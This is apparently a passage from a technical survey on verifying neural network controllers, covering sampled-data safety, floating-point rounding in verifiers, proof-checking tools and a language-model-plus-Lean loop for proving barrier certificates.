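The one-neuron system fails despite its proof when the time between controller updates, T, is long. Suppose T = 1.5 and the state starts at 1. The controller computes a command of −2.28, which is right for that state, but holds it until the next update, when the state has passed zero and reached −3.47. The second command is too weak to bring the state back, and by the following update the state has reached −5.14, well inside the unsafe set.

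The error bound shows which update periods T are certainly short enough to keep the system safe. Inside the barrier at ±2.5, the state's speed is at most 5.5, so it moves at most 5.5T between updates. The controller's slope is at most 3, so the command it holds differs from the continuous one by at most 16.5T. This stays below the tolerance of 0.46 if T is less than 0.028. The estimate is very conservative, since direct calculation shows that the system stays safe for periods up to about 1.4.

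Less cautious methods include the update period in the certificate's conditions. *Safety of Sampled-Data Systems with Control Barrier Functions* (2022) compares the barrier's values at successive updates, for any period below a given limit. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) gives a condition that also guarantees safety between updates.

Abate, Bessa and colleagues run a counterexample-guided loop on the digital controller itself in *Automated Formal Synthesis of Provably Safe Digital Controllers for Continuous Plants*. The learner proposes a linear controller, and the verifier reproduces the controller's finite-precision arithmetic bit by bit, along with the rounding from converting between physical signals and digital numbers. The method applies to linear plants and requires safety only at the sampled instants.

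### Rounding in the controller and the verifier

The solver works with real numbers, while the deployed network computes with a fixed number of digits. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes that idealised network models leave out the number format and numerical optimisations of the final software. Tools that verify the software itself scale poorly to large networks.

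Rounding matters most when the proven decrease is small. The decrease query of Tuncali and colleagues establishes only that V decreases faster than 10⁻⁶. On the boundary of the car's barrier, |2d + 3.6θ| reaches 3.5, so this bound alone covers command errors only up to about 3 × 10⁻⁷. Rounding a single number slightly above 1 to the common 32-bit format can cause an error of 6 × 10⁻⁸, and a network adds up many such numbers. A second query, restricted to the boundary and with 0.7 in place of 10⁻⁶, would also return "unsat" for this car and would raise the guaranteed tolerance to 0.2, far more than ordinary rounding error.

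Rounding inside the verifier is harder to allow for, because it can make the "unsat" itself wrong. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) tested a mixed-integer verifier on image classifiers. They took images for which the verifier had ruled out any small change that would alter the network's answer, then searched for such a change and found one in 82 of 320 cases. The cases paired each of 64 images with each of five implementations of the network's arithmetic, and failures per implementation ranged from 8 to 32. They deliberately chose images for which the verified margin was almost zero, so these figures do not indicate how often ordinary proofs are wrong.

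Sum-of-squares checks have the same problem. *In SDP relaxations, inaccurate solvers do robust optimization* (2018) describes a solver that returned a sum-of-squares decomposition for a polynomial that has none.

One remedy is outward rounding. Whenever the verifier computes a range, it rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, so the range always contains the exact value. This makes the verifier correct about the real-number network, but not necessarily about the deployed one. Different processors and software libraries add numbers in different orders, which can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 when computed from left to right, but 1 if the large numbers cancel first.

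In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove that outward rounding can miss the output of a deployed network for this reason. They tested several well-known verifiers on specially constructed networks, and none was sound for every deployment. The guarantee holds if the deployed network always uses the same order of operations and the verifier follows that order with the same precision and rounding rules. For a controller, the engineer can instead bound the difference between the deployed command and the exact one, and check that the certificate still holds for any difference within that bound.

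### Checking the solver's answer

A counterexample is easy to check, because a few calculations at one state confirm the violation. An "unsat" result is harder to check because it is a claim about every state, and verifiers are too large to prove correct in practice. Instead, a verifier can record the steps of its proof in a form that a much simpler program can check.

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) has a neural network verifier produce a proof that a checker can check. The proof is a tree with branches for the cases the verifier considered. The checker goes through the tree and computes linear combinations of constraints, much as an engineer can check Farkas multipliers. If a numerical error caused a false "unsat", the check fails. If the answer was right but one part of the proof was faulty, an SMT solver can solve that part again.

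The checker can have bugs too, but it is small enough to verify. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes a design that sacrifices some speed to calculate with infinite precision. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) reports that researchers have since completed the first certified checker for neural network verification. Proofs can be very large, but *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) shortened them by 37 to 82 per cent on average and cut checking time by 30 to 88 per cent.

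These tools do not yet fully cover the steering study. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), proof production in the verifier Marabou supports several piecewise linear activation functions, but the car's query contains tanh neurons and a sine, which are not piecewise linear.

For polynomial certificates, an exact check can replace the numerical one. *Exact Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Sums-Of-Squares Representation* (2011) turns the solver's approximate solution into a polynomial with rational coefficients that satisfies the conditions exactly.

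### Certificates checked in Lean

A proof assistant can handle a wider range of functions. Lean is a language for writing mathematical proofs, and a small program called its kernel checks every step. Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, combine it with SMT solvers in a loop where a language model is the learner:

1. The language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, proposes a certificate and, if the system needs one, a controller.
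2. A quick test at sampled states rejects candidates with obvious violations.
3. The program lists every condition that the certificate must satisfy and sends most of them to SMT solvers, with a limit of 30 seconds each.
4. If a solver finds a real violation, the language model receives it and proposes a new candidate.
5. If a solver times out or returns "δ-sat", the language model writes a Lean proof of the same condition and uses Lean's error messages to correct it. Some conditions go to Lean directly.

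The language model can change the proof but not the statement, so it cannot succeed by proving an easier one. Cao and colleagues also proved in Lean that the conditions imply safety or stability.

One of their examples has two state variables, a cosine in its dynamics and the whole plane as its domain. With the sign convention used here, the barrier is B = x₁² + x₂² − 1. Solvers confirmed the other conditions, but dReal could not check the decrease condition because it needs a bounded domain, and another solver timed out. The language model's third attempt at a Lean proof succeeded, showing that the Lie derivative is at most −0.3 on the boundary.

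The loop verified 81 of 105 benchmark systems. It verified 57 with only SMT solvers and 60 with only Lean. The benchmark requires the exact conditions, with no excluded ball around the target. Between them, five earlier tools, including Fossil 2.0, could run on 51 of the systems. They verified 19 under their own conditions, but only 11 of those results met the exact conditions. The loop verified 40 of the same 51.

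Most of the evidence still comes from solvers, since 253 of the 296 conditions in the 81 certificates rest on a solver's "unsat" that the Lean kernel did not check. When Cao and colleagues tried to prove every condition in Lean, they succeeded for 64 of the 81, in about ten minutes each on average. The controllers that the language model proposed in these tests are short formulas, so the results do not show how well Lean proofs would work for a network of a thousand neurons.

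A Lean proof also depends on the equations in its statement. In the two-variable example, the gradient has length 2 on the boundary, so a decrease of 0.3 remains a decrease under any model error below 0.15. Only measurements of the physical system can show whether the real error is that small.
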